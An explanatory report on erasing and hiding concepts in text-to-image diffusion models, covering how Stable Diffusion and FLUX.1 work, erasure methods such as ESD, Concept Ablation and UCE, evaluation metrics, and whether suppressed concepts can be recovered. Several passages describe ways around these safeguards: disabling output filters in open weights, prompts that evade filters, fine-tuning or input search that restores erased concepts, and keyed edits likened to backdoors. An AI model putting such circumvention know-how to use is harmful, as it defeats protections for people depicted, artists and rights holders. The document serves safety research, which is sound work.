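# Erasing and hiding concepts in text-to-image diffusion models, and whether suppressed concepts can be recovered

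## How does a text-to-image model turn words into a picture?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described the design behind Stable Diffusion, a family of models openly released in 2022. Developers train text-to-image models on enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web, and the models learn many things that developers didn't deliberately teach them, including sexual images, the faces of real people, the styles of living artists, and protected characters. Researchers call each of these a concept, meaning anything a user can ask a model to draw and a developer may want to block.

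Developers can respond by erasing a concept, which means editing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to remove the concept permanently. They can also hide it, so that only someone with a secret key can generate it. Either way, they have to change some part of the process that turns a prompt into a picture.

### One generation, step by step

Stable Diffusion consists of three networks: a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. Given a prompt such as "a church on a hill", the text encoder cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token in a table, and passes the vectors through further layers that adjust each one based on its neighbours. The output, usually written $c$, has one vector per token. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to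 place a picture and a fitting description close together in a shared vector space.

The denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture rather than on its pixels. Most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people barely notice, and the strongest pixel-based models of 2021 needed 150 to 1,000 GPU-days of training, much of it spent on that detail. Rombach and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One compresses a picture $x$ into a small array $z$, and the other, the decoder, turns such an array back into a picture. The space of these arrays is called the latent space. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent array is 64 by 64 with four numbers at each position, which is about 1/48 as many numbers as the pixels require.

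To train the denoiser, developers take a picture's latent array, add random noise $\epsilon$ to it, and have the network guess the noise. How much noise they add depends on a step number $t$. The training objective is to make the average squared error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

Nearly every paper on erasure uses the noise prediction, written $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$. This is the network's estimate of the noise in the latent array $z_t$, given the encoded text $c$ and the step $t$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights.

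Generation reverses this process, starting from an array of pure noise, $z_T$. The denoiser predicts the noise in it, the sampling program subtracts part of that prediction, and the slightly cleaner array $z_{T-1}$ goes back into the denoiser. After between 25 and 1,000 rounds, depending on the sampler, the array $z_0$ contains no more noise. The decoder then turns it into a picture of a church on a hill, which varies with the starting noise.

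The predicted noise can also be understood in terms of probability. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) explains that it approximates, up to sign and scale, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images. Removing the predicted noise therefore moves the array towards pictures that are more likely under the model. This is why papers on erasure can describe the same edit as changing a noise prediction or as making a concept improbable.

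### Where the words enter

The text reaches the picture through cross-attention layers, which sit at many points inside the denoiser. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, slightly simplified, each layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,c, \quad V = W_V\,c$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's working representation of the picture, with one row for each location. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned weights, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each location gets a query, and each token gets a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys, the softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the sum of the values multiplied by those weights. A location where a steeple is forming will probably put most of its weight on "church"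 and so receive mostly that token's value.

Only $W_K$ and $W_V$ act on the text, so editing them changes how a word affects the picture and leaves the rest of the denoiser unchanged. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) describe cross-attention as a gateway to the prompt. They compared how the model drew two similar cars from different prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while the self-attention layers, in which parts of the picture attend to one another, contributed in both cases. An edit confined to cross-attention can therefore break the link between a word and an object while much of the model's information about the object's appearance remains in the unedited weights.

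The formula works for any block of numbers $c$ of the right width, even if its rows didn't come from real words.

### Turning up the prompt

A plain noise prediction follows the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which *No Training, No Problem*, a 2024 paper on guidance, calls the standard way to improve the output of conditional diffusion models. Ho and Salimans dropped the condition (in a text-to-image model, the caption) from a random share of the training examples, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. During generation the network runs both ways at every step, and the sampler combines the results:

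$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

The first term is the prediction without text. The bracket contains the difference that the text makes, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies that difference. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the prediction with text. Gandikota and colleagues used 7.5 for their general test pictures. Higher values give cleaner pictures that fit the prompt better, but the pictures vary less.

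The bracketed difference is also useful for blocking a concept, because it isolates the direction that the concept adds. When Gandikota and colleagues magnified this difference tenfold and passed it through the decoder, patterns typical of the named style or object became visible. Reversing its sign pushes the picture away from the concept. A developer can apply that push during generation or train it into the weights. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) sets out the objectives of two well-known erasure methods. Erased Stable Diffusion, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, trains the model towards the reversed difference, while Unified Concept Editing rewrites the cross-attention weights directly.

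### Newer architectures

In Stable Diffusion up to SDXL, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network built mainly from convolutions that shrinks its input and enlarges it again. Newer models have moved away from this design. *Flux-Guard* (2026), a paper on protecting faces, describes a general shift to transformers and gives the example of FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024 without a full technical description. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), researchers at the company, briefly described the design in *FLUX.1 Kontext* in June 2025. A month later, Greenberg (2025) published a longer description, *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, which he had reconstructed from the source code. The two descriptions agree on the main points.

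FLUX.1 still starts from noise in a latent space and ends with a decoder. In between, a transformer predicts a velocity, the difference $\epsilon - x$ between the noise and the clean latent, instead of the noise. Text and image tokens attend to each other in one joint operation, so there is no separate cross-attention layer. One text encoder supplies a vector for each token, and another supplies a single vector for the whole prompt. According to *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering these models, the whole-prompt vector adjusts the scaling and gating inside the transformer's blocks. An edit designed for $W_K$ and $W_V$ in a U-Net therefore needs reworking for FLUX.1, and it would also have to account for this second route by which the prompt affects the image. Gandikota and colleagues ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results may not carry over.

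### Teaching a model something new

Two tools from 2022 were designed to let users add their own subjects, such as pets or teapots, to a model. Both are also relevant to whether suppressed concepts can be recovered.

Textual inversion comes from Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*. The user supplies three to five photographs of, say, a particular teapot. The method adds a made-up word to the encoder's table and searches for the vector $v$ that makes the model best at denoising those photographs:

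$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v), t)\|^2\,\right]$$

The training objective is the same as before, but the weights of the encoder and the denoiser stay fixed and only $v$ is updated. Here $c(v)$ is the encoded form of a neutral sentence that contains the new word. After training, the user can put the made-up word into any prompt. Because the denoiser is unchanged, the new vector can only make it produce images it could already generate.

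*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, changes the model's weights. It also starts from three to five photographs, but captions them with a rare identifier and a class name (as in "a [identifier] dog") and continues training all the layers of the denoiser. On its own, this training tends to make the model slowly forget how to draw other dogs. DreamBooth therefore mixes in pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model generated beforehand, a technique called prior preservation. The whole process took about five minutes on one data-centre GPU. In the paper's user study, raters preferred DreamBooth's likeness to the subject in 68% of comparisons and textual inversion's in 22%.

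DreamBooth's extra power makes its results harder to interpret as a test of an erased model. If the model generates churches again after someone fine-tunes it on photographs of churches, it may have kept the concept all along or relearned it from the photographs.

### Where a developer can block a concept

There are five places to intervene, and they differ in what happens once a developer releases the weights.

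| Place | What the developer does | What someone who holds the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes pictures of the concept, then trains the model from scratch | Teach the model the concept |
| Prompt filter | Rejects prompts that contain listed words or look suspicious | Run the model without the filter |
| Guidance | Steers each denoising step away from the concept | Leave out the steering |
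| Weights | Edits the trained network | Search for other inputs, or train the network further |
| Output filter | Has a classifier blur or withhold finished pictures | Delete the classifier |

Prompt filters, guidance and output filters are code that runs around the network. They can work fairly well on a company's own servers, though *Removing Undesirable Concepts in Text-to-Image Generative Models with Learnable Prompts* (Bui, Doan and colleagues, 2024) cites prompts that got past the filter of the closed model DALL-E. With open weights (parameters that anyone can download, run and retrain), the user decides which code runs. The first Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, for example, but users could switch it off. A block therefore stays with a downloaded model only if it was made by changing the training data or the weights.

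Training on filtered data takes a lot of computing, and the one well-known attempt only partly succeeded. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered pictures at 150,000 GPU-hours and note that users reported worse picture quality. On 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from the filtering, because repeating the training with one change at a time would be too expensive.

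Editing the weights takes far less computation than retraining the model. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". That 2023 claim was too confident. Someone with the edited weights has no filter to switch off, which is an advantage over the alternatives, but can still look for inputs that the edit missed or train the model further. In 2025, researchers were still asking the question in the title of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*

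### How researchers measure the result

For objects, the usual measure is classifier accuracy. Researchers generate a few hundred pictures from prompts such as "an image of a church" and count how often the top prediction of an image classifier, typically a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, is correct. This score should be compared with the unedited model's score, which varies widely between objects. Gandikota and colleagues found that the classifier recognised 99.6% of the French horns generated by unedited Stable Diffusion and 73.8% of the churches, but only 15.6% of the cassette players. A near-zero score after an edit is therefore a much smaller drop for cassette players than for French horns.

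The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP converts both into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them, averaged over many pairs. The differences are often tiny, and a higher score does not necessarily mean a better picture. Gandikota and colleagues report 0.1592 for Stable Diffusion's pictures and 0.1561 for real photographs with the same captions. The scale also varies between papers. Ruiz and colleagues report values around 0.3 for Stable Diffusion after DreamBooth fine-tuning, on different prompts, so it makes sense to compare CLIP scores only within one experiment.

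FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image classifier named Inception turns every picture into a vector of features, and researchers compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these vectors for the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

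A lower FID is better. The standard test uses 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and Stable Diffusion scored 14.50 on it. Small gaps between papers mean little here too. One setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, a guidance method, scored 16.90 in the paper that introduced it and 18.71 when Gandikota and colleagues ran it. Because FID describes the set of images as a whole, a model can lose one concept entirely with hardly any effect on the score.

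To measure nudity, researchers generate a picture for each prompt in a fixed set, most often the 4,703 prompts of the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark (I2P), then run a detector such as NudeNet on the pictures and count the detections. Many I2P prompts contain no explicit term, so the count also includes nudity that the prompts didn't explicitly request. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that NudeNet produced false positives more often for one of its categories, and they checked those pictures by hand.

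## What is the difference between erasing a concept and hiding it?

When an edited model scores near zero for churches on the usual tests, it is tempting to conclude that it can't draw churches any more, or, if the developer kept a key, that only the key will bring them back. The score supports neither conclusion. It supports only the weakest of three claims that people often run together:

- **Suppression claim:** the concept's ordinary prompts no longer produce it.
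- **Removal claim:** the model can't draw the concept by any route.
- **Key claim:** the model can draw the concept, but only with the key.

### The three claims stated formally

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, give a formal version of the suppression claim. Let $\Pr_\theta(x \mid c)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ generates the picture $x$ from the prompt $c$. Let $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ be the set of pictures that show the concept, and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$ the set of prompts that an erasure method sets out to block. The method then aims for

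$$\Pr_\theta(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$$

The condition covers only the chosen prompts, however broad the set. If the set contains only "a church" and "a photo of a church", the condition doesn't cover "a stone building with a steeple and a graveyard". How much this matters depends on the concept. Bui and colleagues point out that there are only a few ways to ask for a cassette player, whereas many prompts can produce nudity indirectly, so nudity is harder to erase with a method that relies on one keyword. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) describes a method that represents a concept by a distribution instead of a single keyword. In tests on celebrities, the method improved an automated score for erasure by roughly 50% over keyword-based methods and made three known recovery attacks less effective.

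For the removal claim, Liu and Zhang describe what failure looks like. If a small change $\delta$ to the weights, together with a modified prompt $c'$, gives the concept a probability above zero, then the method has not genuinely removed it. Turning this around gives a formal condition for success:

$$\Pr_{\theta+\delta}(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} \mid c') = 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } c' \text{ and every small } \delta$$

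Liu and Zhang don't specify how small $\delta$ has to be. Without a limit, every model would fail, because anyone with enough photographs can train a network to draw churches. A workable version probably needs a comparison, such as whether the model relearns the concept faster than a model that had never seen a church could learn it.

A probability of zero is also an idealisation, because researchers can only estimate it from a finite number of pictures. Bui and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each object. If none of 500 pictures shows a church, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

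Besides using prompts or weights, someone could try to recover a concept by giving the model an image, such as a half-finished picture of a church to complete. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, sets an ideal that covers every route. It says the model should not generate the concept "under any circumstances" and should retain no residual knowledge of it. Failed attempts to recover the concept can't prove that a model meets this ideal, however many there are, because a single success would refute the claim.

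The key claim involves two models. Let $\epsilon_\theta$ be the noise prediction of the base model and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ that of the edited model. Let $c_e$ be the encoded prompt for the concept, and $\mathbf{p}$ the learnable prompt, a trained block of numbers that serves as the key. Bui and colleagues state two conditions:

$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) \neq \epsilon_\theta(c_e), \qquad \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e, \mathbf{p}) \approx \epsilon_\theta(c_e)$$

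Without the key, the edited model's output for the concept differs from the base model's. With the key, the two are nearly equal.

Taken literally, these conditions are too weak. An edited model that draws a slightly different church already meets the first one. The training objective asks for more, because it pulls the output towards what the base model would draw for a neutral prompt such as "a photo". More importantly, the conditions leave out the word "only". They require that $\mathbf{p}$ restores the concept, but they don't rule out that some other input does so as well. The full key claim needs a third condition:

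$$\Pr_{\theta'}(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} \mid c', \mathbf{p}') \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } c' \text{ and } \mathbf{p}' \text{ that someone without the key could find}$$

A demonstration that the key works is no evidence for this condition, which needs its own tests.

The removal claim implies the suppression claim. But a developer can't truthfully make both the removal claim and the key claim about the same weights, because a concept that a key can restore isn't gone for good.

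### Avoidance and destruction

Ordinary prompts can stop working for two quite different reasons. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* distinguishes methods that interfere with the model's guidance, so that it steers away from the concept (avoidance), from methods that reduce the unconditional likelihood of the concept, possibly to the point of removing it (destruction). Bayes' rule is a convenient way to see the difference:

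$$\Pr_\theta(x \mid c) \propto \Pr_\theta(x)\,\Pr_\theta(c \mid x)$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to generate the picture $x$ with no prompt. The second is how well the prompt fits that picture. In classifier-free guidance, the model's prediction without a prompt corresponds to the first factor, and the change in that prediction when the prompt is added corresponds to the second.

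Avoidance changes the second factor. The word "church" no longer guides the model toward pictures of churches, but the model is about as likely as before to produce them if something else guides it there. Destruction lowers the first factor for pictures of churches. The word still guides the model in the same direction, but those pictures are no longer likely, so the model produces something similar, perhaps another kind of large building.

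The output for a single prompt can't show whether a concept has been erased or hidden. An edited model prompted for a dog typically returns a clean, coherent picture of something else, and researchers often count this as successful erasure. They reason that an unedited model also returns a coherent picture when given a random string of letters, so if "dog" now has the same effect as gibberish, the edited model presumably no longer contains the concept of a dog.

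A diffusion model tends to produce a coherent picture whatever the prompt is. If the prompt is "dog", a model that has lost all information about dogs might return a park bench, and so might a model that can draw dogs perfectly well but steers away from them. The park bench shows how the model responds to the word, but it gives very little information about whether the model could draw a dog if guided some other way.

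A set of substitutes is somewhat more informative than a single one. Lu and colleagues applied several erasure methods at increasing strength, generated 25 pictures per concept, and compared their CLIP vectors with those of the original pictures. They expected destruction to produce consistent substitutes because the model would keep drawing the same likely neighbour. This happened with gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, and with Task Vector, which first fine-tunes the model towards the concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Erased Stable Diffusion produced more varied substitutes, closer to what the model draws without a prompt. However, avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes, so this test can misclassify a method.

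Lu and colleagues ran a wider set of probes and concluded that most existing methods rely on avoidance. They don't treat the two categories as exhaustive, and some methods looked like destruction under one probe and avoidance under another. Destruction also tends to weaken related concepts more than avoidance does, and it isn't always clear whether that counts as damage. For example, should erasing Van Gogh's style also erase Edvard Munch's? The formal conditions above don't answer this question, because they assume someone has already decided which pictures belong to $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$.

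Avoidance and destruction describe what happened inside the model, while erasure and hiding describe what the developer intended. A developer who aims for erasure may achieve only avoidance. Hiding, however, can't work by destruction. The key that unlocks the concept is only an input, and the edited weights still have to draw the picture, so the model must still be able to draw the concept when given the right input.

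### Removing data and suppressing outputs

"Removal" has a stricter meaning in research on machine unlearning, which studies how to undo the effect of training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes targeted removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training examples on a model's weights, from targeted suppression, which makes certain kinds of output less likely. The literature often mixes the two goals.

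Removing an example from a trained model usually means deleting it from the dataset and training a new model from scratch, because nobody can find the example inside the model and delete it. Some approximations take less computation and come with mathematical guarantees, but researchers developed nearly all of them for classifiers and similar models, and they don't carry over easily to generative AI. Editing a finished generator so that it stops drawing something, or putting a filter around it, counts as suppression. The usual methods for erasing concepts and for hiding them both fall into this category. Bogen and colleagues remark that such methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and look more like alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developer wants.

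They list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods can do. One is that suppressing an output doesn't remove the information, which may remain in the weights and influence other outputs. Another is that removing training data doesn't guarantee that the outputs disappear, because generative models combine what they have learned to produce things that weren't in the training data.

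CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, is an example of the second problem. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include photographs people had taken at Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model still produces a recognisable Mickey.

A developer could delete those photographs too, but it is hard to know where to stop. For Spider-Man, deleting only the copyrighted pictures would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form might work, but it would remove far more than intended. The same difficulty affects the comparison suggested above for the removal claim. A model trained without pictures of the concept is a natural baseline, but someone has to decide which pictures count, and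 even then the model may still be able to draw the concept.

A third mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Researchers usually test a method by prompting the model and measuring its outputs, then describe this evidence about suppression as if it were evidence about the weights. The last two mismatches are that controlling a model's outputs doesn't control what people do with them, and that unlearning one thing often affects others.

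### One procedure with two aims

Erasing and hiding may differ little in practice, as the changing titles of Bui and colleagues' paper on their keyed method show. They posted the first version on 18 March 2024 under a title that began *Removing Undesirable Concepts in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. The second version, from July, was titled *Removing Undesirable Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Learnable Prompts* (2024). The third, from 17 February 2025, was titled *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts*.

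In the first version, Bui and colleagues present the method as erasure. They argue in the introduction that it is desirable to "truly erase" concepts from the models themselves, and in the related-work section they recommend cleaning open models before public release. They don't mention recovery in the abstract. They discuss it only late in the paper, in a short experiment with cassette players, trucks and churches, where they call it an "intriguing property" and compare the learnable prompt to a hidden key that unlocks a backdoor. They also write there that the edited model loses the ability to generate the erased concepts. This can only mean that it can't generate them without the prompt, because the same weights produce churches again when the prompt is supplied.

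By the third version of the paper, recovery had moved from an experiment late in the paper to the title, and an early figure included a column of pictures restored with a "secret key". The aim had changed from removing a concept to controlling who can use it, but the method was essentially the same. In both versions, one part of the training objective pulls the output for the concept's ordinary prompt towards a neutral picture, and the other keeps the output with the key close to the base model's.

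Both versions also report the same main results. On the nudity benchmark, the detector flagged 3.95% of the edited model's pictures, compared with 16.7% for the base model, and the FID was 16.73. These numbers measure suppression and the quality of other pictures, so we can't tell from them whether the concept is gone or only hidden. The terminology changed only partly, and the third version's conclusion still describes the method as a new approach to concept erasure.

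Suppose two developers run this procedure with identical settings. One then deletes the learnable prompt and calls the concept erased, while the other stores the prompt and calls the concept hidden. They release exactly the same weights, so anyone who searches for another way to reach the concept has the same chance of success with either model. Deleting the prompt removes the developer's own convenient way to recover the concept, but it doesn't change what the model can generate.

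### Should suppression be reversible?

In the third version, Bui and colleagues argue for reversible edits. A developer may want to keep a concept from the public while giving approved users controlled access, or offer several tiers of access. Rules also change, and a developer might, for example, hide a protected character and restore it after buying a licence. If the edit had destroyed the concept, the developer would have to go back to an older model or teach the model the concept again.

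Another argument against permanent erasure is political. Lu and colleagues warn that people could use erasure to suppress culturally or politically significant concepts. Hiding only partly addresses this, since whoever suppressed the concept would presumably hold the key.

A company that runs the model on its own servers has less need for a key, because it can offer the base model to approved users and give everyone else the edited one. Keys are more useful when one set of weights has to serve both groups outside the company's control, for instance when customers run the same model on their own machines and only some have paid for access. But then people without the key also have the weights and can search for a way around it.

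The argument for permanent erasure is strongest when a developer releases the weights publicly. The developer can't recall downloaded copies or change the key in them, so a leaked key would work on those copies indefinitely. Liu and Zhang also worry that a concept the model can still draw may resurface by accident, under unusual inputs or after small changes to the weights, which many users make routinely when they personalise a model. They argue that irreversible erasure would leave a model unable to regenerate the content.

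Restricted access to some content has no legitimate purpose. Bogen and colleagues note that removal may be necessary, though not sufficient, when the training data included illegal material such as child sexual abuse images. Editing the finished model doesn't achieve removal in their sense, whether or not a key exists.

Developers may not be able to make erasure permanent. If most erasure methods do work by avoidance, a developer who chooses erasure over hiding will often release a model that can still draw the concept. There is no key to leak, but someone could still find another way to make the model draw the concept.

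## How do erasure methods change the model?

Erasure methods start from a trained model and change some of its weights. They differ in which weights they change and in what the edited model should produce when prompted for the concept. Five methods from 2024 or earlier cover most of the options, and much of the work from 2025 and 2026 adapts them to erase many concepts at once or to work on newer architectures.

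### Steering away from the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) takes the push that classifier-free guidance normally gives towards a prompt, reverses it, and trains the result into the weights. Gandikota and colleagues start from a distribution in which a picture becomes less likely the better it fits the concept. Written for the concept's prompt $c_e$, with $\theta$ for the base model's weights and $\theta'$ for the edited ones, it is

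$$\Pr_{\theta'}(x \mid c_e) \propto \frac{\Pr_\theta(x)}{\Pr_\theta(c_e \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. The noise prediction approximates the gradient of a log-probability, so taking the logarithm, applying Bayes' rule and differentiating turns this into a target for the predicted noise:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

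$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_e, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\|^2\,\right]$$

Training needs the concept's name and two copies of the denoiser, but no photographs. The copy being trained partly generates a picture from the name. The other copy, which stays frozen, predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once without. The training program calculates a target from the two predictions and adjusts the first copy slightly towards it. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times.

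It is worth putting the result back into the guidance formula. If the edited model's prediction without text is still the same as the base model's, the sampler now computes

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \alpha\eta\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

With $\alpha = 7.5$ and $\eta = 1$, the base model pushes the picture towards "church" by 7.5 times the difference the word makes, and the edited model pushes it equally far the other way. This holds only if the edit leaves the model's prediction without text unchanged. The loss contains only the concept's prompt, so it doesn't protect that prediction or the predictions for other prompts.

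The side effects of erasure depend heavily on which weights the developer trains. Gandikota and colleagues describe two versions of their method: ESD-x, which trains only the denoiser's cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which trains only its other layers. When they erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, it disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles barely changed. ESD-u also removed traces of his style from pictures in the style of other artists. The researchers recommend ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for nudity, which the model can produce from prompts that never mention it.

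### Drawing something else instead

ESD trains the model to move away from a concept but doesn't specify what to draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) introduces Concept Ablation, which replaces the concept with an anchor concept, usually a broader category that contains it. For example, the model learns to treat "Grumpy Cat" (a cat famous on the internet) as "cat", or a Van Gogh painting as a painting.

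Formally, they minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between what the base model draws for the anchor and what the edited model draws for the concept. With $c_a$ for the anchor's prompt, this leads to a loss close to

$$L_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\|\text{sg}(\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_a, t)) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_e, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

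The weight $w_t$ depends on the step. The stop-gradient operator, $\text{sg}$, holds the anchor's prediction constant when computing gradients, so that the concept moves towards the anchor and not the reverse. Strictly, the anchor's prediction should come from a frozen base model. Kumari and colleagues save memory by using the model in training instead, and assume that its prediction for a cat won't change much.

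A simpler variant pairs the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat" with a picture of a random cat and applies the ordinary training loss. It learned more slowly and did more harm to related concepts.

To build the training set for erasing Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 images from them with the base model, and replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions. They also trained on the original image-caption pairs with the ordinary loss, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise make the model worse at drawing cats in general. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

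One study compared editing three sets of weights: the text encoder's embeddings, the key and value projections $W_K$ and $W_V$ in cross-attention, or the entire denoiser. Editing only the embeddings worked quickly, but the edited model often still drew the concept when someone slightly misspelled its name. Editing the projections remained effective against misspellings but degraded similar concepts slightly more.

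ESD and Concept Ablation are more similar than their descriptions suggest. With $\eta = 0$, ESD's target is the prediction without text, which would also be Concept Ablation's target if the anchor were an empty prompt. Raising $\eta$ moves ESD's target beyond that prediction, away from the concept. The difference in their training images may matter more. ESD trains on partially denoised images generated from the concept's name, while Concept Ablation trains on noisy images of the anchor. Concept Ablation's loss therefore doesn't directly train the denoiser's response to a partially denoised image of a concept such as Grumpy Cat.

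### Rewriting the projections directly

Since cross-attention reads the text through two matrices, a developer can also calculate new matrices and skip training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do this for $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers. The developer lists the concepts to edit, $E$, and the preserved concepts, $P$. Each edited concept $c_i$ also gets a destination $c_i^*$. For an artist's name the destination might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. If $W$ is one of the old matrices, the new one, $W'$, minimises

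$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W'c_i - Wc_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W'c_j - Wc_j\|^2$$

The first sum gives each edited concept the output that its destination used to have. The second keeps the outputs of preserved concepts where they were. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{E} Wc_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{P} Wc_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

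Computing the edited matrix takes less than a minute. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) generalises TIME, an earlier method that had no list of preserved concepts and only a general penalty for changing the matrix. Each token's vector has hundreds of entries, so a short list of concepts doesn't determine the matrix, and the inverse in the formula may not exist. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that adding a penalty like TIME's to the objective guarantees that the inverse exists and also helps preserve other concepts. Its own method applies the edit repeatedly and produces a sparse matrix, one with many zeros.

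### A two-dimensional example

An example made up for this report shows what such an edit does to a concept. Suppose that each token's vector has two entries and that the old projection $W$ is the identity, so every input comes out unchanged. The edit must change the output for the erased concept, $(1,0)$, to $(0,1)$ and keep the output for the preserved concept, $(0.6, 0.8)$, the same.

These two demands determine the new matrix completely. Its first column is the output for $(1,0)$, so that column is $(0,1)$. The second then has to satisfy $0.6\,(0,1) + 0.8\,w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which gives $w_2 = (0.75, 0.25)$:

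$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit also changes the output for an unprotected neighbour, $(0.8, 0.6)$, from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0.45, 0.95)$. This side effect occurs because the edit acts on directions, which related concepts share. The neighbour equals 0.35 times the erased input plus 0.75 times the preserved one, so its output moves 35% as far as the erased concept's did.

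The old output $(1,0)$ still exists, too. The input $(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3})$ produces it exactly:

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\,(0,1) + \tfrac{4}{3}\,(0.75, 0.25) = (1, 0)$$

The edit moved the concept to a new direction instead of destroying it. The new direction points slightly away from the old one, so it is not where one would look first.

Preserving a different vector could have destroyed the old output. Suppose the developer had preserved $(0,1)$, the destination, instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both columns of $W'$ would then be $(0,1)$, so every output would lie on a single line and no input could produce $(1,0)$. But $(0.6, 0.8)$ would come out as $(0, 1.4)$, and the edit would similarly distort nearly every other output. As long as $(1,0)$ has to become $(0,1)$, a linear edit in two dimensions can't both remove the old output and keep $(0.6, 0.8)$ in place. A real model has far more dimensions,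 which leave more room to do both, but the same conflict can arise.

A real model also has a key and a value projection matrix in every cross-attention layer, and a single input has to restore the old outputs of all of them. If the edit changed each matrix differently, an input that restores the old output in one layer would probably fail to do so in the next. This gives models edited by fine-tuning some protection against recovery of the concept.

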